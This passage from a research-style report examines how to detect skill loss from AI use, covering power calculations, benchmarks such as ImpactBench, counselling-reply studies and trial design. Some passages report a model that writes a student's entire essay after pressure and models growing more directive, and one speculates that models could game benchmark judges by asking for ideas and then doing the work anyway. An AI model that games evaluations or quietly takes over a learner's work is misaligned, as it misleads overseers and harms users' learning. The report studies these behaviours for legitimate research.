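n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

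where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This is the earlier formula for test scores, adapted to an outcome that is either yes or no. With her figures,

n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036 ≈ 820

To notice a loss of skill from her own records, a doctor would need about 820 procedures from before the AI arrived and another 820 done without it afterwards. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 42 such procedures over about three months before (795 in total) and 34 over about three months after (648 in total). At that pace, one doctor would need about five years of records from before the AI and six years from after, and her patients, equipment and experience would all have changed in that time.

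She would expect to find adenomas in 12 patients over 42 procedures, and in seven or eight over 34 procedures at the lower rate. If her skill had not fallen, she would expect to find them in nine or ten of those 34, so the loss is about two patients in three months. Even with that loss, her recorded rate would have roughly a 27% chance of staying level or rising.

Her employer has more data, but perhaps not enough. The table assumes that the same fall affects every doctor and that the patients don't change.

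| Whose records | Unassisted colonoscopies, before and after | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 42 and 34 | 9% |
| One clinic (average of the four) | 199 and 162 | 26% |
| All four clinics | 795 and 648 | 75% |

So a clinic manager who checked the figures carefully would probably find no sign of harm. He might even conclude that the AI was harmless, though the clinic had done too few procedures to tell.

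Marks out of 100 contain more information than a yes or no, so the analyst's manager would need fewer tests. If her unassisted marks typically vary by 8 points from one report to the next, he would need about ten unassisted reports from each period to detect a ten-point fall. He has one from January and one from December. A drop from 70 to 60 between those two could easily be chance, so he would be right not to conclude much from it.

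Large employers can pool data on the work of many people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 software developers. Their individual gains from AI persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster than the gains. A developer who felt more productive would not have seen this from her own work alone. But the data cover work done with AI, so the extra bugs could come from weaker skills, the AI's own mistakes or hurried checking. Only testing developers without AI could show which.

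An industry can sometimes notice a decline in skill that its members don't, as happened in aviation. According to Macnamara and colleagues, after near misses rose and other evidence suggested that pilots' manual skills were declining, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots use those skills regularly. Regulators could see incidents across the whole industry, but nobody collects near misses in report writing.

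### Worry and inconvenience

Many professionals are at least aware of the risk. In the 2026 US survey, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about it. A loss of skill is therefore unlikely to take them entirely by surprise, and the worry may lead some of them to practise.

But the survey doesn't show which physicians have lost skill. A physician may worry because she has noticed herself slipping, because she has read about the Polish study or because she expects AI to get better. Suppose the share who worry is 77% both among physicians whose skill has declined and among those whose skill hasn't. An employer then couldn't learn anything about a physician's skill from her worry. To find out whether worry is related to lost skill, researchers would have to test both worried and unworried physicians without AI, ideally twice.

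Some dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning radiotherapy by hand. This is better evidence than a general worry because they were describing a specific change in their own work, and a couple of them did take longer in the workshop exercise. It gives some reason to think that people can notice a loss of skill, at least when they still do part of the task by hand and an interviewer asks them about it.

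Outages also make people notice how much they depend on AI. One programmer in METR's follow-up compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That describes inconvenience, which people can feel without having lost any skill. Someone used to taking an Uber may still walk as fast as ever, and the call-centre workers seem to have been faster during outages than before they had the assistant.

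The analyst would find it hard to judge from an outage how much skill she has lost. In January, losing the assistant would have lowered her mark by 5 points, from 75 to 70. In December it lowers her mark by 25, from 85 to 60. She will certainly notice that outages affect her work more, but only half of the 20-point increase comes from her loss of skill. The other half comes from the improvement in her assisted reports. To separate the two causes, she would have to remember accurately how well she used to write alone. Forgetting a task completely, as the accountants did, is much easier to recognise.

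### Predicted scores against real ones

To find out whether people can detect their own loss, researchers can ask them to predict their score on an unassisted test, and then give them the test. They need to do this at least twice, because some people are always too modest or too confident. What matters is whether the prediction moves with the score:

unnoticed loss = change in predicted score − change in actual score

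If the analyst's score falls from 70 in January to 60 in December but she predicts 70 both times, the change in her prediction minus the change in her score is 0 − (−10), or 10 points, so she has missed the whole loss. If she instead predicts 62 and then 52, the result is zero, because she has noticed the decline even though she underestimates herself both times. Researchers should ask for the prediction before she sees the test, since a hard question can reveal a gap she hadn't noticed at work. They also need a comparison group without AI, because people may lower their predictions over a year for other reasons, such as reading articles about deskilling.

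The most direct experimental evidence that people miss a loss comes from Bastani and colleagues' trial in maths lessons. According to *Designing Against Deskilling*, the students who practised with the unrestricted chatbot did not recognise that this had made them do worse in the exam. But these students had failed to learn a skill rather than lost one, so they would have had to imagine how they would have done if they had practised alone. An expert who is losing a skill can at least try to remember her earlier work.

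Contractor and Reyes found that students judged AI's effect better when they had access to it while learning about a technical topic. On average, these students estimated that AI had raised their scores on a test a week later by 3.0 percentage points, close to the measured effect of 3.9. Students who had not been allowed to use it thought it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points. Experience may have made people more realistic, although accurate averages can hide large individual errors. However, the students gave their estimates after taking the test. They were also judging a gain, and people may be less willing to recognise a loss.

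In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 participants practised fractions and then predicted how many of six problems they would solve without AI. People who had practised with an ordinary assistant did not differ significantly from people who had practised alone, either in the accuracy of their predictions or in their scores (62% and 65%). With so little difference in scores, the experiment can't show whether people would notice a loss of skill. The setting also favoured accurate predictions, because participants saw the correct solution after every practice problem and knew that the test would be without AI.

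Participants who were more confident that they could do the task without AI scored higher. This shows that people know something about how their ability compares with others', but it doesn't show that they know when they have got worse.

A person who notices a loss of skill still has to act on it. The same experiment gives modest evidence that people will change how they use AI if something draws their attention to it. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short note on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their practice. Their odds of asking for a complete answer were about half those of other AI users (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00), and they did somewhat better on the test (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). Their predictions were no more accurate, so the notes seem to have changed their habits without improving their judgement of their own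 skill. These participants were free to decide how much help to take, but an analyst whose manager sets her deadlines on the assumption that she will use the assistant could notice what she is losing and still have no time to practise.

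## Whether tests of the model can stand in for following its users

If workers and their employers often fail to notice a loss of skill, researchers have to look for it, and following people takes months or years. Several groups have tried the quicker method of testing AI models for behaviour that might cause a loss, such as writing a student's whole essay, and scoring each model by how often it behaves that way. These scores are a useful substitute for following people only if users of high-scoring models later do worse alone than users of low-scoring ones.

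### Simulated users who push for answers

The broadest of these tests is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, from the MIT Media Lab and several universities. Its developers collected 809 criteria from experts and existing benchmarks, on subjects from privacy to emotional dependence. The criteria cover both things a model should do, such as guiding a student towards their own solution, and things it shouldn't do, such as finishing the student's task without teaching anything.

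For each criterion, a language model writes three scenarios, each in a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user, with instructions to push the tested model towards failure. Each scenario fixes a few of the user's moves, such as mentioning a deadline in the third message, so that every model faces similar pressure. After at most six turns, another model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

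In one conversation, a simulated university student with a deadline asked for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The tested model first asked for the student's own ideas. When the student insisted, it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the entire essay. It later refused to invent citations. A test that scored only this refusal would have recorded good behaviour, even though the model had done all the student's planning.

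Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. For learning and skill development, the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%, both the lowest of the 14 subject areas.

The developers warn that the failure rates are not estimates for ordinary use, so models don't necessarily take over five out of six pieces of homework. In a sample of the conversations, reviewers judged that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71%. Real students press for answers too, as they did in the proof course, but the benchmark can't measure how often.

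The scoring is also least reliable on the criteria that matter most for skill. Outside experts' majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But when five experts judged whether a model had taught in gradual steps, any two of them agreed only 44.4% of the time, not much better than chance. Some of them objected that step-by-step instructions are not the same as support for a learner's reasoning. On another set of criteria, about intruding on users' planning, no conversation passed the tests for undesirable behaviour, and the developers want to check the scoring before they attribute this result to the models.

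Small samples are also a problem for single criteria, each of which has only 30 conversations per age group. Models offered teenagers small steps to try for themselves 26.7 percentage points less often than they did adults. That difference would be worrying, since teenagers have the most learning to miss, but it amounts to only eight conversations.

### Counselling replies that do the thinking

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, used real people's words instead of a simulated user. The group, based at York University and the Vector Institute in Canada, uses "cognitive atrophy" for a pattern in which repeated replies shift coping, interpretation and decisions from the user to the model. They gave five models what clients had said in real counselling conversations, and reviewers with clinical training rated a sample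 of the replies. The ratings combine into an index from 0 to 1:

risk = (dependency + empathy + style + warning flags) / 4

The dependency score rises when a reply solves the problem for the user, recommends a course of action, assumes how the user will react or tells them firmly what to do. The style score rises when a reply changes the subject or asks yes-or-no questions instead of open ones. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages and between 0.48 and 0.57 in longer conversations.

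The researchers followed 72 conversations for ten turns each. All five models asked fewer open questions as the conversations went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for closed questions rose by 0.20 for Claude and 0.32 for GPT. Badawi and Dolatabadi (2026) write in *When AI helps too much*, a summary for the Vector Institute, that all the models also became increasingly directive. The detailed results are less uniform. Gemini and Qwen became more directive, though Qwen made fewer recommendations by the end, and Llama changed little apart from the change in its questions.

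The clients had been talking to human counsellors, so a model's reply could not affect what the client said next. The result therefore shows how models respond to later parts of a counselling session, when a client may be more ready for a plan. It can't show a user growing more dependent on a model that encourages dependence. Badawi and colleagues say they measured replies rather than atrophy in users because they had no long-term data on them.

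### Real conversations, one at a time

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, meaning that a person ends up with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone valued or did afterwards, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each outcome.

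A small model first filtered out conversations with almost no potential, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, "moderate" means that the user regularly hands over significant decisions, and "severe" means that the user hands over many decisions in several areas of life. In one group of conversations, users sent romantic partners messages exactly as Claude had written them and kept coming back for the next one, for 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

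Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. The model's ratings are approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, so the model could still have confused severe cases with moderate ones.

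A rate per conversation can also understate how many people are affected. If severe cases occurred at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations in a year would have a 53% chance of at least one. The cases probably cluster among fewer people, who would each have many. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the cases were distributed among users, because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts.

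Users' approval is a poor substitute for any of these scores. Among the conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received higher approval than average.

The study provides little evidence about how common skill loss is, because its definition deliberately excludes most of it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill but can still see the world accurately and act on their values. Similarly, an analyst whose assistant writes her report on gas prices would probably get the lowest rating every month, however much worse she became at writing it herself.

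### What a cheap test offers

Testing a model is faster than following its users. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial ran from 2021 to 2025, and any chatbot available at its start would have been obsolete by the end. A developer can run a new model through all 4,854 ImpactBench scenarios before release, when no user has yet been harmed, and repeat them after each change. Even the counselling benchmark, which relies on human experts, took only 218 hours of their time.

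These tests can also show whether an attempted fix changed the model's behaviour. If a company instructs its assistant to give students hints instead of writing their essays, and it still writes the essays when students insist, the company can tell that the instruction has failed without a year-long study.

Ibrahim and colleagues proposed a way to combine simple tests of the model with studies of people. Researchers would start with what users are trying to do and how they work with the model, since someone who delegates a whole report differs from someone who asks for comments on a draft. They would then specify how a particular behaviour is expected to affect people, and measure the effect with a mix of experiments, real conversations and simulated users. Once experiments with people had confirmed the link between the behaviour and its effect, a simple test of the model could replace them.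 The benchmarks described here provide such a test but do not yet confirm the link.

### The missing check against unassisted performance

No published study appears to have compared a model's score on either benchmark with how well its users later worked alone. ImpactBench says that passing one of its criteria doesn't show that users become better learners, and leaves that connection to future research. The experts who reviewed the scoring checked whether the automated judge had read the conversations correctly. Correctly judging whether a model wrote a student's essay doesn't show how that affected the student.

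The closest thing to a check comes from a university course on AI. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) classified 14,637 chatbot replies to 203 students by how much of the task each reply left to the student.

| What the reply did | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Gave a complete solution | 55.2% |
| Explained an approach for the student to apply | 40.3% |
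| Gave a hint | 0.3% |
| Prompted the student to think or try | 2.0% |
| Gave no real help | 2.2% |

The students later took three exams without AI. If direct help reduces learning, students who received more of it should have done worse than others with similar earlier marks who had made similar kinds of request. Those who received more direct help scored slightly higher on two exams and slightly lower on the third, and all three differences could be due to chance. How direct the replies were explained only another 1 to 2% of the variation in scores.

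This is weak evidence against the proxy, because almost all the replies were solutions or explanations, and the automated classifier's most common error was confusing the two. Students received so few hints that the study could hardly have detected a benefit from them. Lee and colleagues also point out that students weren't assigned to different kinds of reply, so the results don't show what the replies caused.

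Other evidence is more encouraging. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared students in an undergraduate statistics course by how they had actually used AI. On one quiz without help, those who had used a guided version scored 16 points higher than those who had used an unrestricted one, though the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 33. They had no such advantage in assisted practice. But students' habits partly determined their group, so the better students may have ended up with the guided version.

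Earlier randomised experiments allow a rough check of whether a score for a model's behaviour predicts how much its users learn, though each compared just two tools. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, any sensible score would have ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, and GPT Tutor's users did do better in the exam. The same score would have ranked the hint-giving tutor above ordinary ChatGPT in Bassner and others' programming experiment, but neither group learned significantly more than the other. Finished examples helped people learn to write cover letters, but a test that penalises finished work would have given the tool that provided them a lower score.

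*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutors, similarly finds that such tutors can improve learning, but that high scores for teaching quality are not enough to show that a tutor has done so.

### Simulated users have no skill to lose

ImpactBench uses conversations that end after six turns, and acknowledges that they cannot represent the erosion of a skill. Simulating a whole year, with a language model playing the analyst through a hundred reports, wouldn't fix this, because the model's knowledge of gas prices would be the same after the hundredth report as before the first.

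A developer could instruct the simulated analyst to lose 0.1 point of skill each time she delegates a report. After a hundred delegated reports she would be 10 points worse, but only because the developer had assumed it. Such a simulation might still be useful for testing how an assistant treats a user who is losing skill, but it can't show whether real users lose skill.

The simulation would also have to reproduce how people's habits change. Suppose a real analyst delegates 20% of her work at first and half a percentage point more after each report. By the hundredth report she delegates about 70%. A simulated analyst who stayed at 20% would look realistic in any single conversation, but by then would be practising more than twice as much as the real one.

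Even over short tasks, simulated users differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators and found the simulators too cooperative, too alike and too rarely frustrated, which made the AI agents they tested look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulators were the worst proxies for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Such checks are recent; in 2025, *SimulatorArena* reported that no benchmark had systematically tested whether simulated users were good proxies for human evaluation.

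Cooperation matters a great deal for skill, because a frustrated student demands the answer where a cooperative one would accept a hint. ImpactBench keeps its simulated users from being too cooperative by telling them to persist. But then how hard they push depends on the developers' instructions rather than on students' habits.

Researchers could instead estimate from real people's messages how their abilities are changing. Mitchell and colleagues see promise in this approach, but warn that without proper validation such estimates are only weak approximations that may not hold in other contexts. For example, an analyst's prompts might become shorter because she is losing skill, or because she has learned which details she can leave out.

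### How to validate a proxy

To validate one of these scores, researchers would need to score a range of assistants, randomly assign people to use them, and test everyone without AI before and after. If the score is valid, people assigned to higher-scoring assistants should gain more unassisted skill, or lose less. *StudentBench* (2026) already uses part of this method. It ranks AI tutors by how well real students do on unaided tests after live tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. TutorBench instead has a language model judge tutors' replies to students invented by experts. Running both benchmarks on the same tutors would show whether TutorBench's scores predict how much real students learn, at least in the short term.

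The number of assistants matters as much as the number of people, because each assistant supplies only one score to compare with one average result. The correlation that researchers observe will also be weaker than the true one, because chance affects each average:

observed correlation = true correlation × √[τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)]

Here τ is how much the assistants' true effects on skill vary, σ is how much results vary among people with the same assistant, and n is the number of people per assistant. The table shows the approximate chance of a statistically significant result with 1,000 people, assuming τ is 2 points, σ is 10 points and the true correlation is 0.8.

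| Assistants | People per assistant | Observed correlation, on average | Chance of detecting the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.75 | 30% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.72 | 65% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.65 | 90% |

A study of five popular chatbots would therefore probably fail even if the score were a good one. Researchers can give one model twenty sets of instructions, from "always supply the answer" to "never supply it", rather than test twenty different models. This also separates behaviour from general quality. In ImpactBench, models ranked in nearly the same order for showing desirable behaviour as for avoiding undesirable behaviour (a rank correlation of 0.94). Some models may be better at everything, including explaining, and people could learn more from them for that reason alone.

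The experiment would also need a group without AI. A score could rank twenty assistants perfectly even if all of them reduced people's skill, and only a comparison with people who had no assistant would show this. Participants should also use the same version of each assistant that the researchers scored. ImpactBench tested models through the interface that programmers use, but finished products can add memory or a learning mode that changes how the model helps.

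A successful result would apply to the kind of person and task in the experiment. A score that predicts how much algebra teenagers learn in a month might not predict whether an experienced analyst keeps her skill for a year, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with working professionals.

They would also have to repeat it once developers start training models to score well, as ImpactBench suggests they could. A model might learn to ask for the student's ideas and then write the essay anyway, much as the model in the psychology example did. If the automated judge gave credit for the question, the model's score would rise even though the student learned no more than before.

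## What a study of users over time would need

Researchers would need to test people repeatedly while they use AI to check a benchmark against users' later skill, or to find out whether the analyst's fall from 70 to 60 came from her assistant. Several trials have followed chatbot users over time, but those Mitchell and colleagues cite lasted three to twelve weeks and concerned feelings and relationships. A study of skill would have to run longer and test how well people work without AI.

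### Naming the skill and the loss in advance

"Writing reports" is too vague to test. Researchers might instead test whether someone can explain a month's gas prices to a board in 600 words, within two hours, using a data table and a search engine but no AI. They need to specify which resources are allowed, because a test with sources and a test without them measure different abilities. Trattner (2026) makes this point in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposed protocol for studying people who check facts with AI.

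Before they start, the researchers should also publish which result would count as harm and how large it would have to be. If they measured ten unrelated abilities and AI affected none of them, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant difference.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a four-stage framework for making such choices. The evaluator first lists the people an AI affects and what each of them wants. At the energy company, the analyst wants good reports and a skill she can take to another job, the trainee wants to learn, and the board wants correct figures. Second, the evaluator chooses an ability for each person and a way to measure it, such as how many errors the analyst finds in a faulty draft. Third, the evaluator writes down how the AI might change that ability, in a form that the results could contradict. If the analyst loses skill because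 the assistant plans her reports, her planning should decline more than her sentence writing. Finally, the evaluator measures how people perform alone, how the AI performs alone and how they perform together, and compares the results over time and separately for each group.

Mondal and Bhardwaj want companies to register all this before they deploy an AI. They answer the objection that choosing which skills matter is subjective by saying that a benchmark involves the same kind of choice, but an unstated one. This is a fair answer, but they illustrate the framework with an invented company, so it still has to be tried in practice.

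Asking people whether they have lost skill would be much cheaper than testing them. In *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Subramanya and others surveyed knowledge workers twice and found that heavier AI use was associated with more dependence, and more dependence with a stronger sense of fading skill. But people may overestimate or underestimate how much skill they have lost, so a survey can't replace the tests.

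### Baselines, matched questions and a comparison group

Participants should take the first skill test before they get the AI. This is becoming difficult because many workers have used AI for years, so their first score already includes any effect it has had on their skills. Researchers can recruit people who are about to receive an assistant for the first time, or accept that they will measure only further change.

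Later tests need new questions, since people remember old ones. Suppose December's test is 4 points harder than January's. An analyst whose skill hasn't changed will seem to have lost 4 points. The comparison group's scores will also drop by 4 points, so the difference between the groups will still be accurate. But nobody will be able to tell skill loss from missed learning, because that requires knowing how much each group has changed since its own start. Trattner recommends rotating matched sets of questions. With three sets, a third of the people would start with each one, so that every set is used equally often at every date. Markers should get the January and December answers mixed together, with no indication of who had the AI.

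The timing of a test can change the result. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which 69 young people learned to program over ten sessions, some of them with an AI coding tool. On a test without AI right after the sessions, the two groups scored about the same (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations). A week later, on a test of modifying code, those who had used the AI were 0.41 standard deviations ahead. Chance could explain the later lead in such a small trial, but the result is still a reason to test more than once. In a workplace, researchers could also ask everyone to stop using AI a day or two before each test, so that the surprise of losing it doesn't lower anyone's score.

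A series of tests is of little use without a comparison group. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and others in which people judged claims with the help of an AI. Over the four weeks, their accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined. But the study had no group that went without AI, so fatigue or harder items might have caused the decline.

The result also depends on what the comparison group does. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later get 70% of questions right after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after no practice. Practising with AI gives the same score as practising alone, but a score 10 points higher than not practising. For the analyst, the relevant comparison is with colleagues who write the same reports without AI, because no employer will pay analysts to stop writing for a year.

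The study should also record how often people ask the AI for help, whether they get answers or hints, and whether they write something before asking. Software logs are better for this than participants' memory. In the logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, some participants' reports of their AI use didn't match the logs.

### A twelve-month trial, step by step

Suppose several companies randomly assign some of their analysts an assistant for a year. All the analysts take an unassisted test at the start and every three months afterwards. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups at the end, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that difference is 2 points. It is close to the average gain of 0.19 that Contractor and Reyes found in short experiments,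 and at the top of the range that Fan recommends planning for.

With the difference d in standard deviations, the earlier formula for the number of people per group becomes

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / 0.04 = 392

Adjusting for scores on the baseline test roughly halves this number. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, starting scores account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in final scores, so the trial needs 51% as many people. Some people will also leave during the year. If 30% do, the researchers have to divide the number they need by 0.7, the share who stay, to get the number to recruit.

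| Step | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Compare final scores only | 15.68 / 0.2² | 392 |
| Adjust for baseline scores | 392 × (1 − 0.7²) | 200 |
| Allow for 30% dropout | 200 / 0.7 | 286 |

The trial therefore needs 572 recruits. Trattner calls this kind of dropout calculation a starting point, because it gives the right number of finishers only on average. To be 95% sure that 200 people in a group finish, the researchers would need to recruit about 305 for that group.

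If the two groups end the year with equal scores, the 95% confidence interval will run from about −0.14 to +0.14, which rules out a loss of 0.2. A statistically nonsignificant result would not always rule it out, since an estimated loss of 0.10 would have an interval from −0.24 to +0.04. Trattner recommends deciding in advance which differences are too small to matter, and concluding that the groups are equivalent only if the whole 90% interval falls within those limits. With limits of ±0.2, the trial would have about a 75% chance of reaching that conclusion if AI made no difference.

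Each quarterly probe is much less informative on its own. If the loss grows steadily to 0.2 over the year, it is only 0.05 after three months, and detecting that would take 16 times as many people as detecting 0.2. A year may also be too short for some skills. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that in the Chinese schools, the full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear, although this depends on students' memory of their start dates.

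A two-year trial could need fewer people. If the loss doubled to 0.4, about 50 finishers per group would be enough. Even if 30% of the remaining participants dropped out each year, researchers would need to recruit only 102 people per group. But if the loss levelled off at 0.2 after the first year, the longer trial would need 408 per group, because more people would drop out and the loss would be no larger.

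### Finding out whether the skill comes back

After the twelve-month test, the researchers could randomly assign half of the AI group to work without AI for three months while the other half continue using it. Suppose the AI group scores 60 at twelve months and the comparison group scores 70. Three months later, those who stopped score 66, while the scores of those who continued and the comparison group haven't changed. Those who stopped have regained 6 of the 10 points. Having half the group continue helps the researchers check whether any of that rise came from taking another test.

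The speed of recovery would help to explain the loss. If scores return to normal within days, people had probably become less attentive or less persistent, as Budzyń and colleagues suspected of the Polish doctors. A slow return over weeks would suggest that people were relearning the skill. The researchers should therefore schedule a probe in the first week as well as at the end.

This phase would be less reliable than the main comparison because it splits one group in two. With 200 finishers per group in the trial, this phase would have only about an even chance of detecting a full recovery from a loss of 0.2. Researchers who care as much about recovery as about the loss would need roughly twice as many people in the AI group.

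### Threats and remedies

Taking five unassisted tests in a year also gives people practice. If practice preserves skill, the tests will reduce the loss they are meant to measure. Trattner proposes randomly assigning people within each group to take either the intermediate tests as well or only the first and last. If AI users who skip the intermediate tests lose 3 points relative to their comparison group, and those who take them lose 1, the extra tests have hidden 2 points of the loss. Occasional testing would then also be an easy way to protect skill. Researchers can limit the problem by withholding people's results until the study ends.

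People in the no-AI group may use AI anyway. Suppose 20% of them use it as much as the AI group does, while 10% of the AI group never use it. The difference in use between the groups is then 70 percentage points instead of 100, and a true effect of 0.2 appears as 0.14. To detect that smaller effect, the trial needs about 583 recruits per group instead of 286. Blocking AI on work accounts helps, and so does promising people that they won't be penalized for admitting they used it. Researchers should keep those who admit it in the analysis and compare everyone by the group they were randomly assigned to. The people who admit it may be the busiest or least confident, so excluding them would make the groups no longer comparable. Researchers can then divide the result by the difference in use, 0.14/0.7, to recover the 0.2, provided that being in a group affects skill only through AI use.

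Some people will refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR had this problem in the 2026 follow-up to its trial with programmers. Starting in August 2025, 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. But a growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Among newly recruited developers, AI appeared to shorten tasks by only 4%, with a confidence interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that AI would have helped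 most.

In a study of skill, refusals like these could hide a loss. Suppose 40% of analysts rely heavily on AI and would lose 10 points over a year, while the rest would lose 2. The average loss is 5.2 points, but if all the heavy users refuse to join, researchers will measure a loss of 2. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't select. It is also considering assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, though it expects this to put off even more people. A study of skill almost has to assign people this way, because if the same analyst alternates between tasks with and without AI, any skill she loses will affect both kinds of task, and researchers will have nothing to compare her with. They can at least offer the baseline test to people who refuse to join, to see how they differ from those who do.

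Dropout can distort the result even when the same share of people drop out of both groups. If the 70% of AI users who finish have lost no skill, but the 30% who left had lost 0.7 standard deviations, the average loss is 0.21 standard deviations, and none of it will show in the final test scores. Trattner recommends reporting how the conclusion would change under several assumptions about the people who left. Paying people to take the final test, even if they have dropped out of the rest of the study, would reduce the need for these assumptions.

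The AI will probably change during the year. An upgrade makes it harder to tell which version caused the effect, though the comparison is still fair because the other group has no AI and the probes don't involve the model. Trattner recommends keeping a record of model versions, prompts and outputs. The researchers could also use a frozen model, which would be easy to describe, but participants might abandon it for something newer. Or they could allow upgrades and start people in two waves, six months apart, to see whether people at the same stage of use do differently with different versions.

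Averages can also hide opposite effects. If AI raises experienced analysts' scores by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers trainees' scores by the same amount, and the two groups are equal in size, the average effect is zero. The trial described above would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference of 0.4 between the groups. It would need four times as many people to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. The researchers should name a few groups in advance, as Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one that seems to have been harmed.

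### Why heavier use is not a randomised cause

Good usage logs make it easy to compare heavy users with light ones, but that comparison can undo the benefit of randomisation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a version of ChatGPT, and measured outcomes such as loneliness and how much people socialised. Li and colleagues point out that worse outcomes were associated with heavier use, which participants chose for themselves, and not with anything the researchers had assigned at random. Someone who is becoming lonelier may have more time to talk to a chatbot.

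The same could happen with skill. Suppose an assistant has no effect on anyone's ability, but half of the analysts have twice the workload of the others. The busy ones use it for ten hours a week, and their scores fall by 8 points over the year because they are too tired to learn from their mistakes. The others use it for two hours a week, and their scores fall by 2 points. Each extra weekly hour of AI use then seems to lower scores by 0.75 points, although the workload caused the whole difference. Researchers can adjust for workload and other causes only if they have thought to measure them.

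EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Brazilian middle-school students different levels of access to an AI for a creative task. When the researchers withdrew the AI for a second task, students who had used it lost their advantage. Those who had relied on it more heavily did worse than students who had never had it. The first result is good evidence because the researchers controlled access. The result for heavy users is weaker evidence if the students chose how much to rely on the AI.

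To find out what heavier use does, researchers have to vary it at random. The logic-puzzle study did this by making AI help expensive for some people and cheap for others. An employer could randomly assign analysts different monthly allowances of AI requests. The researchers would then compare people by the size of their allowance, whether or not they used all of it.

### Designs that let people keep the AI

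A year without AI is a lot to ask, and testing is also expensive. Giving 572 people five two-hour tests would take 5,720 hours, or about three years of one person's working time. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that this cost should be compared with the cost of the harms an evaluation prevents. That assumes there is a harm to prevent, which the trial is meant to find out. Li and colleagues argue, more usefully, that the amount of evidence should depend on the product. A tool for one isolated task needs less study than an assistant that people use every day.

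Four other designs ask less of the participants.

| Design | Time without AI | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the style of help | Tests only | Whether hints preserve more skill than answers | Can't show whether both are worse than no AI |
| Introduce the AI in a random order | Until a person's turn comes | The effect of the first months of use | The comparison group disappears |
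| Use outages | Minutes or hours | How people cope when they suddenly lose the AI | Outages are rare and the work may differ |
| Schedule AI-free periods | A fixed share of the work | How much practice is enough | The periods are practice, so they may hide a loss |

In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates answer questions from an AI before being taught the subject, then take lessons and a test. They then randomly assigned the students to recall the material at intervals that adapted to them, recall it on a fixed schedule, or study with an AI however they liked. After seven weeks, they concluded that lasting learning depends on how AI-supported practice is structured. A company could run a similar trial for a year with two versions of its assistant, one that drafts paragraphs and one that asks questions first. Volunteers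 would have less reason to refuse, although some might turn to another chatbot for their drafts.

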